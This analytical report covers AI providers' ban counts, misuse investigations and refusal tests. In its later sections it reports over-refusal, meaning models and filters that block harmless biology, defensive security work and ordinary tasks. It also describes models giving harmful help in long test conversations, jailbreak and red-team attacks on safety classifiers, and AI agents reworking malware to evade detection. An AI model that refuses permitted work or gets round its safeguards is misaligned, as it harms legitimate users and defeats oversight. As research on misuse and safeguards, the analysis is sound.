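| Link to generative AI, 2025, without Amazon's reports | Reports (at least) |
|---|---|
| Using AI tools to alter abuse files, without prompts | 145,000 |
| Not enough information to tell | 133,000 |
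| Trying to generate abuse material with uploaded images and prompts | 30,000 |
| Abuse material in training data | 12,000 |
| Generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as grooming by chat | 3,000 |

About 7,000 of the 1.5 million reports, or less than 0.5%, definitely involved a user who had generated or possessed AI-made abuse material. The true number is probably higher, because the 133,000 unclear reports could include many more. NCMEC also counts 182,000 reports of offenders possessing, generating or attempting to generate such material, which matches the sum of the rows for 145,000, 30,000 and 7,000. This total doesn't measure how often image filters fail, because it includes failed attempts.

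The quality of reports matters to the police as much as their number. NCMEC lists companies whose reports mostly lacked enough information to work out where the offence took place. The list for 2025 includes Amazon's AI division, xAI and Character Technologies, which runs a chatbot service. Reports from Amazon and xAI improved markedly in early 2026. Providers could publish how many of their reports NCMEC could refer to a particular police force, which would give them less reason to file thousands of useless ones.

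### What the European tables cover

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the breakdown that Anthropic's ban count lacks. OpenAI's tables for 2025 sort its actions by type of violation, detection method and restriction applied. They cover only people in the EU, and only ChatGPT, its search feature, custom GPTs, a developer forum and the video generator Sora 1, not the API. Anthropic's tables run from May to December 2025, cover only the Claude.ai features that fall under the law, and include web addresses that its search supplier blocked on its behalf. Readers therefore can't use them to break down the 1.45 million bans of late 2025 by cause.

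The law separates illegal content from content that only breaks a company's terms, but the counts in each category are a poor guide to how much content was illegal. In its report for 2024, OpenAI explained that it checks content against its own rules first, and considers the law only if the content passes and somebody has alleged that it is illegal. It therefore recorded everything it removed on its own initiative that year as a breach of its terms, and would have recorded a photograph of child abuse the same way.

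OpenAI counts each user complaint under the category the user picked, even if its reviewers find a different violation or none. If a user dislikes a GPT's politics and reports it as a scam, OpenAI counts that as a scam complaint.

The reported response times can also mislead. OpenAI calculates the median time for each subcategory, then reports the median of those medians for the broad category, regardless of how many complaints each subcategory received. Suppose one subcategory has 10,000 complaints and a median of 40 hours, while two others have five complaints each and medians of one and two hours. OpenAI would report two hours for the whole category.

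Some complaints may get no answer. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), describes a test from September 2025. Researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin, had two conversations with ChatGPT about self-harm and eating disorders, and reported harmful replies. Twenty reports from one test account are too few to estimate how often OpenAI ignores its users, but they are a reason not to assume that little went wrong when few complaints are upheld.

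OpenAI's 2024 report has a section on accuracy and possible error rates, but it gives no error rate for account closures. It says that people usually review violations that can lead to a closure. It also says that a newer moderation model's labels, as distinct from decisions to ban accounts, scored 42% better on a combined measure of precision and recall. The report doesn't give the starting score, so the rise could have been from 0.5 to 0.71 or from 0.6 to 0.85.

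Google is harder to compare with either company. It publishes how many reports it makes to NCMEC but not what share involves AI, as Ars Technica notes. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) covers its very large platforms and its search engine, but not the Gemini chatbot.

OpenAI also counts government requests for user data. In the first half of 2026, it received 620 requests for details such as names and payment records, up from 224 in the previous six months. Requests for the content of chats rose from 75 to 146, and emergency requests rose from 10 to 28. These increases don't measure misuse, because the police may want a chat for an investigation unrelated to AI, such as a burglary.

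### Figures that would make the counts useful

A published breakdown of bans by reason would help most. Suppose scripts had opened 10 million of the 11.4 million banned accounts, another million belonged to people in unsupported places, and 400,000 had broken the usage policy. Only 3.5% of the bans would then concern what people did with Claude. The total would be the same if 8 million of the accounts had been used for fraud, but a policy drafter would respond very differently. Anthropic could also publish reversals by reason. If most of the 42,000 reversals involved location, for example, it would know which rule or detector to fix.

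Calculating a ban rate would require the number of active accounts. For example, 11.4 million bans would be 4% of 285 million accounts but 20% of 57 million. The EU requires companies to publish their average monthly users there, and OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports 185.6 million for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2026. But this figure excludes people who never use search, and OpenAI warns against using it for anything other than the EU requirement. Anthropic has said only that its EU figure was "well below" 45 million, the threshold at which the EU can designate a platform or search engine as very large. KPMG notes that services with this designation must undergo a yearly outside audit.

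A provider could also audit its bans to estimate what share are mistaken, which appeals can't show. It would draw 1,000 bans at random, including ones that nobody appealed, and have people outside the enforcement team review each from scratch. If they found 50 mistakes, the true error rate would probably be between about 4% and 6.5%. For Anthropic's bans in early 2026, that would mean between 430,000 and 740,000 mistakes. At ten minutes per ban, the review would take about 170 hours, or roughly a month's work for one person.

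## What investigations of misuse show, and where banned users go

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish threat reports that describe, for a small number of cases, what banned users were trying to do and how much the AI helped them. An audit of 1,000 bans could show how many were mistakes, but not these details. Investigators pick the cases they find most notable, so the reports are good evidence of how misuse works, but not of how common it is.

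### From a lead to a published case

An investigation can start with a flag from a classifier or a tip from another company. OpenAI's February 2026 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes a case that began with a lead from Meta. A ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, was writing articles and Facebook posts that praised Russia's role in Africa and criticised Ukraine and the West.

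Investigators then look for other accounts in the same operation. In one case, users in Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay were all generating material about Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader whom Argentine authorities had arrested. A shared topic is weak evidence of a connection, but one Russian-speaking user also had ChatGPT translate instructions for running fake accounts, apparently for a colleague in Pakistan.

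The provider then searches the internet for the model's output. It has the original text, so an exact match is strong evidence. In the Africa case, an article on a Ghanaian news site matched one that ChatGPT had written for the user, except that somebody had deleted the em-dashes to hide its origin and left a garbled sentence. But a match doesn't show how the text got there. OpenAI found comments on X that ChatGPT had written for a user linked to Rybar, a Russian media network. The accounts that posted them had no declared connection to Rybar, and OpenAI could not confirm how the comments had reached them.

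After banning the accounts, the investigators estimate what the operation achieved. For influence campaigns, OpenAI uses the Breakout Scale, which rates how far content spread from 1 to 6 but doesn't measure whether anybody believed it. In Category 1, the content stayed on one platform and did not spread beyond the operation. In Category 4, it reached mainstream media. The operation in the Africa case had few followers on its Facebook pages, but it reached the low end of Category 4 because African news sites published articles under the name of a "Dr Manuel Godsin", who probably doesn't exist.

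The Rybar case suggests that the AI's writing made little difference to how far a post spread. ChatGPT wrote seven posts in response to a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X. One, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views. Another, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. The network could easily have replaced the posts if ChatGPT had refused to write them, but rebuilding its audience would have been much harder.

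### Two campaigns that almost nobody noticed

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. Both reached ChatGPT through VPNs, because OpenAI doesn't offer it there.

One group blamed data centres for rising electricity prices in the United States. Its members probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial government clients, and they posed online as Americans. They asked ChatGPT for comic strips about a grid operator's auction prices, based on an article in a real regional newspaper. Accounts on X then posted the strips next to links to real news stories. The other group criticised American tariffs and technology policy. It asked for cartoons that showed President Trump but not China's leader, Xi Jinping. One user called the accounts he ran a "water army", a Chinese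 term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with comments.

| What the users wanted | What ChatGPT did |
|---|---|
| Short comments and images about data centres and electricity bills | Produced them |
| Short comments and cartoons about tariffs | Produced them |
| Work reports on running fake accounts | Wrote and edited them |
| Insults aimed at Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li" | Refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks |
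| A design for a system to monitor "key persons" on social media | Gave general advice on storing data, but none on collecting it |

The refusal to insult Li is the clearest success in the table, but it doesn't show that the models reliably protected dissidents. OpenAI says the tariff group generated large batches of comments in Chinese, including some meant to harass dissidents and some that repeated antisemitic tropes. The company doesn't give the wording of the prompts or the number of refusals. The operators may have found a phrasing that worked, or the model may have responded differently to similar requests.

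OpenAI learned more from the work reports than from the comments, though the reports probably did less harm. They described how to build believable personas, keep backup accounts and separate the accounts' activity so that Facebook wouldn't notice the coordination. If the model had refused to edit the reports, the investigators would have had less evidence.

OpenAI put the activity in Category 1. Most of the posts it found had little or no engagement. The campaigns had already published the posts that ChatGPT wrote for them, so their failure despite its help isn't evidence that refusals or bans stopped them.

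OpenAI also had a stake in what it was investigating. It builds data centres, and the X accounts it linked to the tariff group had falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. None of those X accounts seems to have posted text from ChatGPT, so OpenAI relied on other evidence. They repeatedly amplified the group's accounts, and once, accounts from both sets quoted the same unrelated user's post within a few hours of each other. OpenAI acknowledges that the campaign exploited existing public concerns about energy prices. The fake identities are a good reason to ban the operators, but they aren't evidence that Americans who complain about their electricity bills are part of a foreign campaign.

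### The smear campaign that ChatGPT refused to plan

In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. She had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia and soon afterwards became prime minister. The user proposed spreading negative comments about her and emailing complaints to politicians from fake accounts posing as foreign residents, but the model refused to help.

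At the end of the month, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report clearly about the same campaign. Investigators found a hashtag from the report on several platforms, alongside memes that did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. The most popular meme they found on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108 views. According to the user, platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

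The refusal kept ChatGPT out of the planning but did not stop the campaign. It may have made the plan worse or slower, but there is no similar campaign planned with ChatGPT's help to compare it with. OpenAI learned that the campaign had gone ahead because the user came back. If OpenAI had banned the account after the first request, it might never have seen the status report.

The user also sent ChatGPT reports on other operations. In one, his unit claimed to have made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, with fewer than 150 of the posts (under 0.3%) getting over 300 shares or comments. But he also described officers putting up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, and operators spreading a fake obituary of a living dissident. Engagement is a poor measure of that kind of harm, because a poster may frighten a relative even if nobody shares a photograph of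 it.

The scams in the February report probably took money from real victims, though the amounts are uncertain. One network, very likely in Cambodia, advertised a fake dating agency to Indonesian men. An AI chatbot posing as a receptionist sent them to Telegram, where staff used ChatGPT to write and translate affectionate messages, then asked for larger and larger payments for "tasks", such as a deposit on a hotel room. The staff's messages suggest they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify this, and scam workers may exaggerate to please a supervisor.

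Another group posed as lawyers and promised to recover money that people had lost to fraud. It used OpenAI's models to make a fake New York bar association card, but most often it used ChatGPT to translate messages.

### Harmful uses made of harmless requests

A request to translate a message looks the same whether it comes from a fraudster or a hotel receptionist. Many of the requests in OpenAI's cases are like this:

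| Request | An innocent reason for it | What pointed to the real purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Translate messages between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff | A factory has foreign managers | The same operation calculated a "kill" value, the amount to extract from each victim |
| Pull usernames out of a text and format them for a worksheet | A marketing team is tidying its data | The same accounts wrote comments for invented Americans |
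| Invite a policy analyst to a paid consultation | A consulting firm needs an expert | The firm's claims about itself did not fit how its staff used ChatGPT |
| Explain how to install face-swapping software | Somebody is making a comedy video | The request came from the group that wrote the consulting firm's emails |

The investigation did not settle the consulting case. The firm claimed to be in Hong Kong, but its staff wrote in the simplified characters typical of mainland China and kept mainland business hours. OpenAI thought the firm might be trying to recruit American officials as intelligence sources, but couldn't establish whether it had sent the emails.

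Investigators can do better than a filter because they can combine clues. Suppose that one account in 10,000 belongs to a scam network. Suppose too that three habits, such as translating requests for payment late at night, are respectively 20, 20 and 50 times as common among scam accounts as among others. If the habits are otherwise unrelated, then

odds after the clues = odds before × 20 × 20 × 50.

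The odds rise from 1 in 9,999 to about 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. With only one of the weaker clues, the probability would be 0.2%. Real clues overlap, so an investigator would need more than three to reach 67%. Still, no classifier could reach that probability from one translated message.

A ban on personal attacks against private individuals concerns content, so a model can often apply it to the text it is about to write. The model can apply a ban on fraud, which concerns purpose, when the user reveals that purpose, as the man planning the campaign against Takaichi did. In isolated cases, workers in the dating scam identified themselves, for example by giving their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice. But most fraudsters presumably don't reveal what they are doing, so a drafter shouldn't expect the model by itself to enforce a ban on fraud. The ban works mainly as grounds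 for closing accounts once other evidence has built up.

Replacing the rule about users' purposes with more rules about content would hurt other people. A ban on comments that blame data centres for electricity prices would have blocked the Chinese campaign's posts, but also those of residents who oppose a data centre in their town. The campaign deceived readers by posting as Americans it had invented, which the text of a comic strip doesn't reveal.

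Still, users who hide their purpose get less help. Someone who can't mention that he is planning a smear campaign has to ask for each part separately and fit the parts together himself. The user who asked for a monitoring system and got general advice on data storage still had most of the work to do.

### What 832 banned accounts did

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a larger group, 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and Anthropic's investigators found the accounts. Guru and colleagues chose those with enough detail to show what the user had done, so people whom Anthropic stopped after a message or two are probably missing. The sample is also a tiny fraction of the company's millions of bans.

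The researchers summarised each account's activity and sorted it using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Preparation was far more common than work inside a victim's network:

| What the account used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection | 84.4% |
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Moving through a network after breaking in | 6.5% |

They also scored each account from 0 to 100, with up to 35 points for the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how far the model and product could enable the harm, and up to 30 for the actual or potential consequences. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the next six.

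Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. The ratio of higher-risk to low-risk accounts went from 33.5 / 66.5, or about 0.50, to 56.1 / 43.9, or about 1.28. If the real mix of attackers had stayed the same, Anthropic would have had to become about 2.5 times as good at finding and documenting higher-risk accounts, relative to low-risk ones, to produce this increase. That is a large change for one year, but not impossible for a company that was deliberately looking for dangerous users. Better detection could easily explain part of the rise.

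Because the score counts how much the model could help, a more capable Claude could raise it even if attackers asked for the same things. That is reasonable for a provider that wants to know how dangerous its service is becoming, but it makes the trend less useful as a measure of whether attackers have changed their behaviour.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled users averaged about 16 distinct techniques and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic takes this narrow gap as a sign that AI now does technical work for people who couldn't do it themselves. That is plausible, but the analysis has no comparison group of attackers who didn't use AI, so it can't show how large the gap used to be.

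### Faster attacks or new ones

Much of the evidence from 2026 supports the common view that AI mostly lets attackers do what they already did, but faster. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described productivity gains in researching targets, deceiving people and writing malware. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) summed up the cyber cases in Anthropic's September threat report as "Cheaper attacks, not new ones".

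The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, took a similar position on 24 November in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). It had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI agents. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers were using software designed for authorised security testing, and that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. The agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run, but they were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, at least for now. The agency thought ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

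There are exceptions. Google found an attacker with a zero-day exploit, which targets a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and believes the attacker developed the exploit with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google may have prevented that by discovering it first. A May report by Google Threat Intelligence Group, which draws partly on work for companies that attackers had broken into, described a shift towards "industrial-scale" use of AI.

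AI has also reduced how much of an attack needs a person. In its September report, Anthropic writes that in most of its cyber cases the AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed what it stole. A Russian espionage group had AI agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer detected it. Evading detection is an old method, but defenders used to gain some time when they identified a group's tools, because the group had to rebuild them. Attackers who automate the rebuilding can take that time away.

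The view therefore describes the attacks seen up to November fairly well, but it could soon be out of date. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built, and the test contained no deliberately planted flaw. This result doesn't show that criminals are using models for such difficult attacks, but they may soon do so.

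Speed alone can also create new victims. An attacker who wants money will attack a target if

chance of success × gain > cost of the attack.

Suppose an attack on a small dental practice has a 1% chance of success and would bring in $20,000. The expected gain is $200. If a skilled person has to spend $1,000 worth of time on the attempt, the practice is safe because the attack isn't worth the effort. If an AI agent can do it for $50, the practice becomes a target, even though the method and the weakness are both years old. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, made a related point when he warned that people could now exploit long-tolerated weaknesses "at a scale that was once unimaginable" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

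This suggests that information is often the wrong thing for a usage policy to restrict. Explaining a well-known weakness gives an attacker little more than a search engine would, but an agent that tries the weakness on 10,000 companies overnight does work he previously lacked the labour to do. A policy could therefore allow explanations fairly freely and put conditions on letting an agent act against systems that the customer hasn't shown they have permission to test.

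### Where refused users go

Some banned users open another account, and others already use several services. The man writing about African politics asked ChatGPT to write prompts for Google's Gemini and to edit an image that Gemini had apparently made. If OpenAI bans such a person, he loses one of several tools, and Google may not know about the ban unless OpenAI shares what it found.

Users can also move to open-weight models, which no provider can monitor. The Chinese user's status reports mentioned teams experimenting with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on their own machines. A state agency with hundreds of staff can easily set up a local model. According to Martin, the NCSC thinks attackers' costs have fallen largely because of widely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The agency did not report how many of those attackers had first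 tried a service that refused them.

Resellers let banned users keep using the same proprietary models under somebody else's name, which is one reason providers prohibit unauthorised resale. Criminals can also get access by stealing it. In one of Anthropic's cases, they stole a company's AI API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Closing the company's account would have punished the victim as well. If the company had replaced its keys weekly, as Anthropic requires of verified cybersecurity customers, the stolen key would have worked for a week at most, though the thieves might have been able to steal the next one.

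Traffic on services that offer many models gives a hint of what people use open-weight models for. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to models from many companies, published *State of AI* with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in December 2025. Role-play accounted for about half of the tokens that open-weight models processed on the service. This is weak evidence that people who want romantic or sexual role-play move to models that don't refuse it. The study didn't follow people whom other services had turned away, and companion apps also use open-weight models because they are cheap. Counting tokens also raises role-play's share, since an app typically sends the whole story so far with each new message. And Claude and ChatGPT would allow much role-play, such as a fantasy adventure.

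Measuring a ban's effect properly would mean following the same people before and after it, including on services they moved to, and a single provider can't do that with its own logs. Researchers have come closer on social media, where posts are public. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2021), Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied two Reddit communities that moved to their own websites after Reddit acted against them. Both became less active and attracted fewer newcomers, but members of one, a forum for Donald Trump's supporters, showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation after the move. An online community depends on its members and suffers when some stay behind, whereas a scammer who needs translations loses much less by switching to another model.

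### Why a detour can still matter

A ban can reduce harm even if most users move. Let d be the share of banned users who continue elsewhere, and k the harm they do there as a fraction of what they would have done on the original service. Then

share of harm prevented = 1 − d × k.

If 80% of banned users continue and are 70% as effective as before, the ban prevents 44% of the harm. If they all continue and are just as effective, it prevents none. The Takaichi campaign shows that d can be high for a determined state agency. We can't estimate k from it, because nobody knows how the campaign would have gone with ChatGPT's help.

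There is some reason to think k is below 1 for many users. The people behind the two campaigns in the June report probably had Chinese models available, yet they used VPNs to reach an American one that bans them. OpenAI says it can't determine why. They may have preferred ChatGPT's English, found it more convenient or been used to it. Whatever the reason, they apparently expected to lose something by switching to a Chinese model.

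Added cost matters most for attacks that are barely worth making. The attack on the dental practice cost $50 and had an expected gain of $200. If a ban forced the attacker to buy resold access for another $100, he would still go ahead, but he would no longer attack a smaller practice with an expected gain of $120. Someone who buys from a reseller also risks being cheated and has to trust a stranger with a record of his requests.

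Delaying an attacker can matter because many attacks depend on a weakness that someone will soon fix. If a hospital takes 14 days to install an update and a ban delays the attacker by ten, he has four days left to attack. The same delay would matter little to a romance scammer, who can find new victims next month.

A ban also limits what the provider's own investigators can see, because they can't follow the user to another service or to his own computer. They could watch a suspicious account for longer to learn who else is involved, but letting it continue is hard to justify when its owner is taking money from victims every day. Sharing leads between companies makes this choice easier, because the next provider can recognise the person when he arrives.

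How much a user loses by moving also depends on what he wants to do. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the best proprietary ones by 6 to 12 months. If they are right, withholding the best models from someone looking for unknown flaws could give defenders that long to find and fix some of those flaws. But someone who wants to exploit an old flaw in an unpatched server may need only an open-weight model he can already download.

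## How well refusals work in controlled tests

OpenAI could report that ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, but not how many of a hundred similar requests it would refuse. A controlled test can measure this. Testers prepare a set of requests, decide in advance which ones the model should answer, send them all and count the mistakes.

### Two kinds of mistake

A model or filter can answer a request that it should refuse, or refuse one that it should answer. Each mistake has its own rate:

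missed-harm rate = harmful requests answered / all harmful requests in the test

over-refusal rate = harmless requests refused / all harmless requests in the test

It is easy to reduce either the rate of harmful answers or the rate of mistaken refusals to zero if the other is ignored. A model can avoid ever helping a poisoner by refusing every request, or avoid ever turning away a pharmacist by answering every request.

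Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for how dangerous it looks, and the provider refuses every request that scores above some threshold. The invented figures below are for a test with 200 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests.

| Refuse at a score of | Harmful requests answered | Missed-harm rate | Harmless requests refused | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 or more | 4 | 2% | 80 | 8% |
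| 50 or more | 16 | 8% | 20 | 2% |
| 80 or more | 50 | 25% | 2 | 0.2% |

Lowering the threshold from 50 to 30 cuts the missed-harm rate by six percentage points and raises the over-refusal rate by six. Because harmful requests are rare outside the test, these equal changes affect very different numbers of requests. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, the provider refuses 9,999 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stops. The lower threshold is worthwhile only if one harmful answer does more damage than about 10,000 needless refusals. Help with a nerve agent could well do that much damage, but an insulting limerick would not.

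A provider can set different refusal thresholds for different users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the model to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. But to reduce both kinds of mistake at once, a provider needs a model or classifier that is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

### What the autumn system cards report

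Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, gives both rates. The two names refer to the same model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong filters for biology and hacking. Vetted customers can get Mythos, which has looser filters. Anthropic kept this arrangement when it released version 5.2 of both in November.

Anthropic tested the model with harmful and harmless requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. It ran the tests once through the API with no system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's first message) and once with the system prompt that Claude.ai uses. It left out the filters that normally surround the model. The table shows the missed-harm rate, which is 100% minus Anthropic's "harmless response rate".

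| Model | Missed harm, API | Missed harm, Claude.ai | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

Adding the system prompt to Fable 5.1 cut its missed-harm rate to about an eleventh and made it refuse roughly one harmless request in 300. A business that connects to the API and writes no safety instructions gets the behavior shown in the first column, unless a filter blocks the exchange. On Claude.ai, Sonnet 5 made more mistakes of both kinds than Fable 5.1.

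Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on the API came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case the model declined to name a dose for injection, then gave details on how to inject more safely. Anthropic counted answers like this as failures because they included procedural detail, although many of them discouraged drug use. A charity that works with addicts might count the same answer as a success. Some of the 5.33% is therefore due to strict grading, and anyone drafting a policy that allows harm reduction would need to regrade the answers under that policy.

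Anthropic reports one combined score for the seven languages, which could hide a low score in one of them. If the harmful requests were split equally among the languages and Fable 5.1 scored 96% in six of them, an overall score of 94.67% would mean it scored about 87% in the seventh.

Longer conversations are harder for Fable 5.1 than single requests. To test them, Anthropic's policy experts described a user's character, aims and tactics, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, played the user. Anthropic then graded each conversation against a rubric for the type of risk being tested. In child safety, Fable 5.1 handled 99.90% of single harmful requests on the API safely, but it behaved appropriately throughout in only 84% of the longer conversations (±6 percentage points). In some of the failures, it gave overly specific answers about grooming. Anthropic thinks these answers would give abusers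 little help, because literature on protecting children contains the same detail.

On Claude.ai, the model behaved appropriately in 100% of the longer child safety conversations. If the API test's six-point margin is a standard 95% confidence interval, that test had about 140 conversations. Even with a perfect score on 140 conversations, the true failure rate could be around 2%.

Anthropic's experts also read the transcripts and found that the model sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes agreed to requests it had already declined. But it tended to keep refusing the most dangerous steps. In a test about influence operations, it helped write messages for a social media campaign, then declined to produce the posting schedule and fake account histories that would have disguised who was running it.

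Anthropic wrote these tests, chose the rubrics and published the results, so it could have made its model look good. But it reported that the new model did worse than its predecessors on single harmful requests, which is some reason to trust the figures.

OpenAI takes its test conversations from difficult examples in real use, choosing cases that its existing models handled badly. It warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The main measure is "safe completion", which means that neither the answer nor any action the model takes breaks OpenAI's safety policies. A model can achieve this by answering only the safe part of a question.

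In OpenAI's tests of requests designed to get forbidden help with hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of such an improvement can come from the choice of tests. If two equally good models each fail on a random 100 of 1,000 requests, a test made up only of the first model's failures would give it a score of 0% and the second model about 90%. OpenAI acknowledges that its older models score low on its fixed set of attacks because it designed the set to defeat them. To check that Astra hadn't just learned to recognise one attacker's style, OpenAI generated half of the set with a second automated attacker that it had not used in training.

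OpenAI also reports that Astra improved on both kinds of mistake. OpenAI's definition of over-refusal includes adding excessive or judgemental warnings to an answer, whereas Anthropic counts only requests the model declined to engage with. A reply that gives a patient the figure after three paragraphs of warnings might therefore count against Astra but not against Claude.

Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro (2025) reported changes from the previous model instead of rates, so readers could tell whether unjustified refusals had become more or less common, but not how common they were.

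### From harmless words to blocked biology

Researchers began measuring over-refusal systematically in 2023, when models often refused a request because of a single word. For *XSTest* (2023), Röttger, Kirk and colleagues wrote 200 unsafe questions and 250 safe ones that sounded dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of the safe questions outright and partly refused another 22%.

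*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) used language models to generate 80,000 harmless questions that sound harmful, about 1,000 of them especially hard. Models that refused more of the toxic requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9. Most of the apparent progress in safety at the time came from models refusing more readily, rather than getting better at telling toxic requests from harmless ones.

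Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests in Anthropic's API test, but the test left out the filters, which caused most of the refusals that Fable's users complained loudly about throughout the summer. A provider that publishes only its model's over-refusal rate leaves out many of the refusals its customers experience.

The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, noticed that Anthropic had listed Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in the same table of test results. Because the two are the same model, any difference between their scores comes from the safeguards. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, Fable scored 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos, and the loss came from tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

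The filter probably interrupted more than 5.1% of tasks, because a weaker model takes over flagged requests and can still finish some of the tasks. If the weaker model finished 60% of the interrupted tasks that Fable would have completed, the filter must have interrupted nearly 13% of all tasks to cause the 5.1-point loss.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) measured how often models needlessly refuse to help people who defend computer systems, using 2,390 requests from an American student competition in which teams protect networks from simulated attackers. Models refused requests containing security terms 2.7 times as often as equivalent requests in neutral words. They refused 43.8% of requests for help making systems harder to attack, one of the most useful defensive tasks. Telling the model that the user had permission made refusals more likely, so a policy that only asks customers to state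 their authorisation might not help honest ones.

Anthropic's models show the same tension. Anthropic reports that, in tests with its coding agent, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Fable 5.1's filter, however, blocked significantly less defensive security coding than Fable 5's, though still more than Opus 5's. For that comparison, Anthropic sampled real security-related traffic and had a language model decide which sessions were purely defensive. This is more realistic than using invented questions, but the language model could miss some of the filter's mistakes if it misjudges the same sessions.

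Fable 5.1's filter allows searches for security flaws in source code, the human-readable version of a program, but blocks them in the compiled version that computers run. Defenders usually have the source code of their own software, while attackers often don't. The rule is reasonable, but it also blocks a hospital that wants to check old software whose maker has gone out of business.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Fable 5's early biology filter stopped some sessions mid-task, which disrupts the user's work far more than one unanswered question does. One user joked that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made" even after Anthropic's August update.

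A filter that judges biology requests by topic alone, blocking all work with toxins or pathogens, also blocks some of the people trying to cure or prevent disease. Constantin gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that came from toxins in snake venom, and notes that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against.

### What better classifiers cost

Anthropic tested its first classifiers for blocking chemical and biological weapons requests on an older Claude model. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* that 86% of 10,000 machine-written attacks succeeded against the unprotected model, and 4.4% against the protected one. The classifiers increased refusals in real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, which could be due to chance, and increased the computation needed for an answer by 23.7%.

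An earlier prototype had been harder to defeat. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, none of 183 participants found a technique that worked on all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. When Anthropic let the public attack a more usable version in February 2025, four of 339 participants got through all eight levels within about a week.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that refused 0.05% of real traffic and added only about 1% to computing costs. Red-teamers, people a company invites to attack its safeguards, spent about 1,700 hours on it. They found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a system's safeguards across a range of requests.

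| | 2025 classifiers | 2026 classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals added in real traffic | 0.38 percentage points | 0.05% |
| Wrong or right, refusals per million conversations | about 3,800 | about 500 |
| Added computing cost | 23.7% | about 1% |

The savings come mainly from checking most conversations cheaply. A small detector examines everything, and only what it flags goes to a larger classifier. The average cost is then

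cost of the first check + share passed on × cost of the second check.

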